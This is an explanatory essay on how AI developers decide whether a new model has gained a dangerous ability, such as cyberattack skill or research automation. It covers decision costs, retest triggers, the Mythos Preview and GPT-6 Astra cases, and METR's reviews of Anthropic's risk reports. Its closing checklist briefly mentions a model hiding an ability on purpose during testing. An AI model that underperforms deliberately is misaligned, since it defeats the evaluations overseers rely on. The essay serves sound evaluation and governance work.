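If a developer misses a dangerous ability, criminals may use it before anyone notices. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published or stolen weights. A false alarm usually does less harm, but customers wait longer or get refusals, and people who defend computer systems lose a useful tool. After several false alarms, staff may also stop taking alarms seriously.

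Let *p* be the probability that the new version has the ability, given all the evidence. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. On average, it is cheaper to treat the version as dangerous if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss would cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever *p* is above about 4.8%.

A test that finds nothing may not bring *p* below that level. Suppose the developer starts with a 20% suspicion. Its test detects the ability in 70% of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. After a negative result, the probability is still

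(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 7.3%

so the developer should keep its restrictions or test further. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 90%, a negative result would bring the probability down to 2.6%, low enough for release. Better elicitation can therefore change the decision even when the test result stays the same.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely, and a company that wants to sell a model has a reason to underestimate *M*. The formula still helps separate disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about the stakes. It also shows why a temporary restriction needs less evidence than a cancelled release. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public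 about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the government. A two-week delay is worthwhile if there is a serious chance that the tests will find something.

### What triggers new tests

The trigger for retesting a model should be more sensitive than the threshold for deciding that it has crossed a line, because an unnecessary retest wastes only the resources used to run it. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. The second version, published in October 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements.

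The research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead centres on regular Risk Reports, which assess the risks from all the company's models together.

The table compares these triggers with those in the other main policies and in California's law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

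| Text | What triggers a new assessment or report | What the trigger rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or a fixed period of further improvements | Change record and calendar, plus measurement where test scores are used to estimate effective compute |
| Anthropic, from version 3.0 | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or the release of a significantly more capable model | Calendar and measurement |
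| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model, a significant change in how customers can use an old one, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Change record for the first two, measurement for the last |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The first release of a new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Change record for the first, measurement for the second |
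| EU Code of Practice | A change that undermines the earlier risk assessment, such as further training, new tools or more computing power per answer, and a regular six-month update for the most capable models | Mostly change record and calendar |
| SB 53 | A new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one | Change record, as the developer interprets it |

A trigger based on a change record works before anyone has run a test, but it can catch only the kinds of change that its writers anticipated. For example, a developer could make a model much better at long tasks by letting it reason for ten times as long. That wouldn't set off a trigger based on training compute, but the EU Code explicitly mentions this kind of change.

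Triggers based on measurement are circular because a developer can't know that an update brought an unexpected gain until it has tested the update. The practical solution is to run a small automatic test on every update and a full assessment if that test shows a gain. The EU Code similarly calls for light-touch evaluations at points the company sets in advance, such as certain amounts of training compute.

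A developer should compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment, because small gains can add up unnoticed. Ten updates that each add 3 points to a test score may each look insignificant beside the previous version, but together they add 30 points. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic compares a new model with those in the latest Risk Report.

Calendar triggers catch gradual changes, but models can now change a lot in six months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows almost threefold between two reports six months apart.

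SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report rather than run a particular test, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies, so a company can influence how often it has to publish a report. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a group called The Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required reports. A breach would be harder to show if a company kept the old name and called the change minor.

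The thresholds also change. Anthropic lists version 3.0 of its policy as effective from February 24, 2026. It released three more versions by May 26, and the last of these revised one of the thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. A statement that a model "has not crossed the threshold" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the policy version.

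### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described the model as far better at cyberattacks than Claude Opus 4.6 and gave access only to selected organisations. The evidence of the model's skill at cyberattacks supports some of the four claims about a new ability much more strongly than others.

The first claim, that the two versions differ, is easy to accept because Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a new model and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone about that.

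The second claim is that the new version scores higher than chance would explain. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded very rarely and Mythos Preview often. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested both models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. In the first round, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. In a later round, it completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts.

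The exact test for small samples shows that the difference between three completions in ten and none in ten could be luck, but the difference between six and none probably isn't. The rise from three to six could also be luck (*p* ≈ 0.37), so it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had improved between the rounds. But the results of Anthropic's test and AISI's are in the same direction, and together they are good evidence for the second claim.

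The third claim, that Opus 4.6 could not do these things even with the best elicitation, has much less support. On the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 occasionally succeeded, so Mythos Preview's advantage there was reliability. On AISI's network, Opus 4.6 got halfway on average. If it had a 5% chance of completing the network on each attempt, it would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Supporting the third claim would require a much longer search for ways to get Opus 4.6 to succeed.

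The evidence doesn't establish the fourth claim, that the ability appeared abruptly. Completing the network is an all-or-nothing measure. The average number of steps gives partial credit, and it rose from 16 to 22. That looks more like a large improvement than a sudden appearance. Only Anthropic could test the checkpoints in between.

Anthropic also said that it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these attacks, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. If that is true, the ability is emergent in the sense that nobody specifically trained the model for it. It may still have been predictable, because a model that gets better at repairing software will probably get better at finding flaws in it. Showing that nobody foresaw the gain would require forecasts made before the tests.

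Anthropic didn't need the third or fourth claim to justify restricting access, because a safety threshold concerns what the new version can do, whether or not the old one could do it too. Three complete runs showed that Mythos Preview could capture AISI's network, but not that it could capture a well-defended one, since the network had no staff trying to stop the attack.

The restriction also seems to have been a separate judgement rather than the result of a formal threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi finds it odd that the company's August 2026 report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models. A developer can still act when no threshold applies, but then outsiders can't compare its decision with a rule published beforehand.

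### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and it kept the full abilities for a small group of testers.

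OpenAI therefore acted on its suspicion 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. Acting on a wrong suspicion would have lost the company some weeks of internal work, while waiting on a correct one would have left its staff using a model at the Critical level without the stronger controls. Acting early therefore fits the cost formula well. But OpenAI made both judgements itself, so the September decision only weakly confirms the August one.

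"Cannot rule out" is also an awkward rule to apply repeatedly. Tests can never fully rule out an ability, so any advanced model could in principle meet that standard. But a company could also stop testing early and say it had ruled the ability out. A better rule would state how thorough the search has to be and require precautions until the search is complete.

### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

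Anthropic also took this precautionary approach in May 2025, when it activated a stronger set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't clearly rule out that the model needed them. Its decisions about AI that speeds up AI research have been different.

In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

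METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because too few people took part and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even unanimous answers leave considerable doubt in a small survey. If none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model can replace a junior researcher, up to 18% of the whole staff could still think so.

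A larger sample would not make the answers accurate, however, because people can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, although their tasks had taken 19% longer.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

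METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR's autumn investigation supported this objection, as METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI. Yet according to KSL, a news outlet, METR also said that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. A survey that asks only whether AI can replace a researcher would miss this kind of speedup.

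In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that the company held this rating with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated and could no longer rule out an ability.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold.

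In November METR published a review based on a private version of the August report and other internal data. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold and that the public report understated how much progress had sped up. Outsiders can't fully check this view because Anthropic cut some of the evidence from the published review.

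OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to uncertainty in August. OpenAI couldn't exclude that Astra had crossed its threshold, so it took precautions. Anthropic, with weaker tests than before, maintained that its models hadn't crossed its own threshold. Since METR agreed that the risk was low, Anthropic's choice probably did little harm. But an early-warning threshold is useful only if the company notices promptly when a model crosses it, and METR published its view almost four months after the date its assessment covered.

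On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the acceleration threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It changed its position the next day. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale that the company had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

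Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Cotra explains that the July version of the policy also counts progress that Anthropic only expects, so the company can decide early, without waiting for proof from a finished model. But the decision then depends on a forecast that outsiders can't easily check. If the company publishes the forecast with its date, outsiders can at least compare it with later scores.

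### Evidence for each claim

1. **The two versions differ.** The tester needs a reliable change record, a comparison of the weights, or a statistical test showing that the outputs have changed by more than chance allows.
2. **The new version scores higher than chance would explain.** She needs results for both versions on the same sound tasks, under the same conditions, with an interval for the difference. She also has to check for leaked answers and cheating, and allow for the number of tests she ran.
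3. **The old version could not do it.** She needs the old version's best results after at least as much elicitation as the new one received, including many attempts and, where possible, fine-tuning. She should publish the extent of the search and show that it could find an ability hidden on purpose.
4. **The ability arrived abruptly, or nobody predicted it.** For abruptness, she needs graded scores from checkpoints between the two versions, and ideally from repeated training runs. To show that nobody predicted it, she needs forecasts made before the tests, along with the methods behind them.
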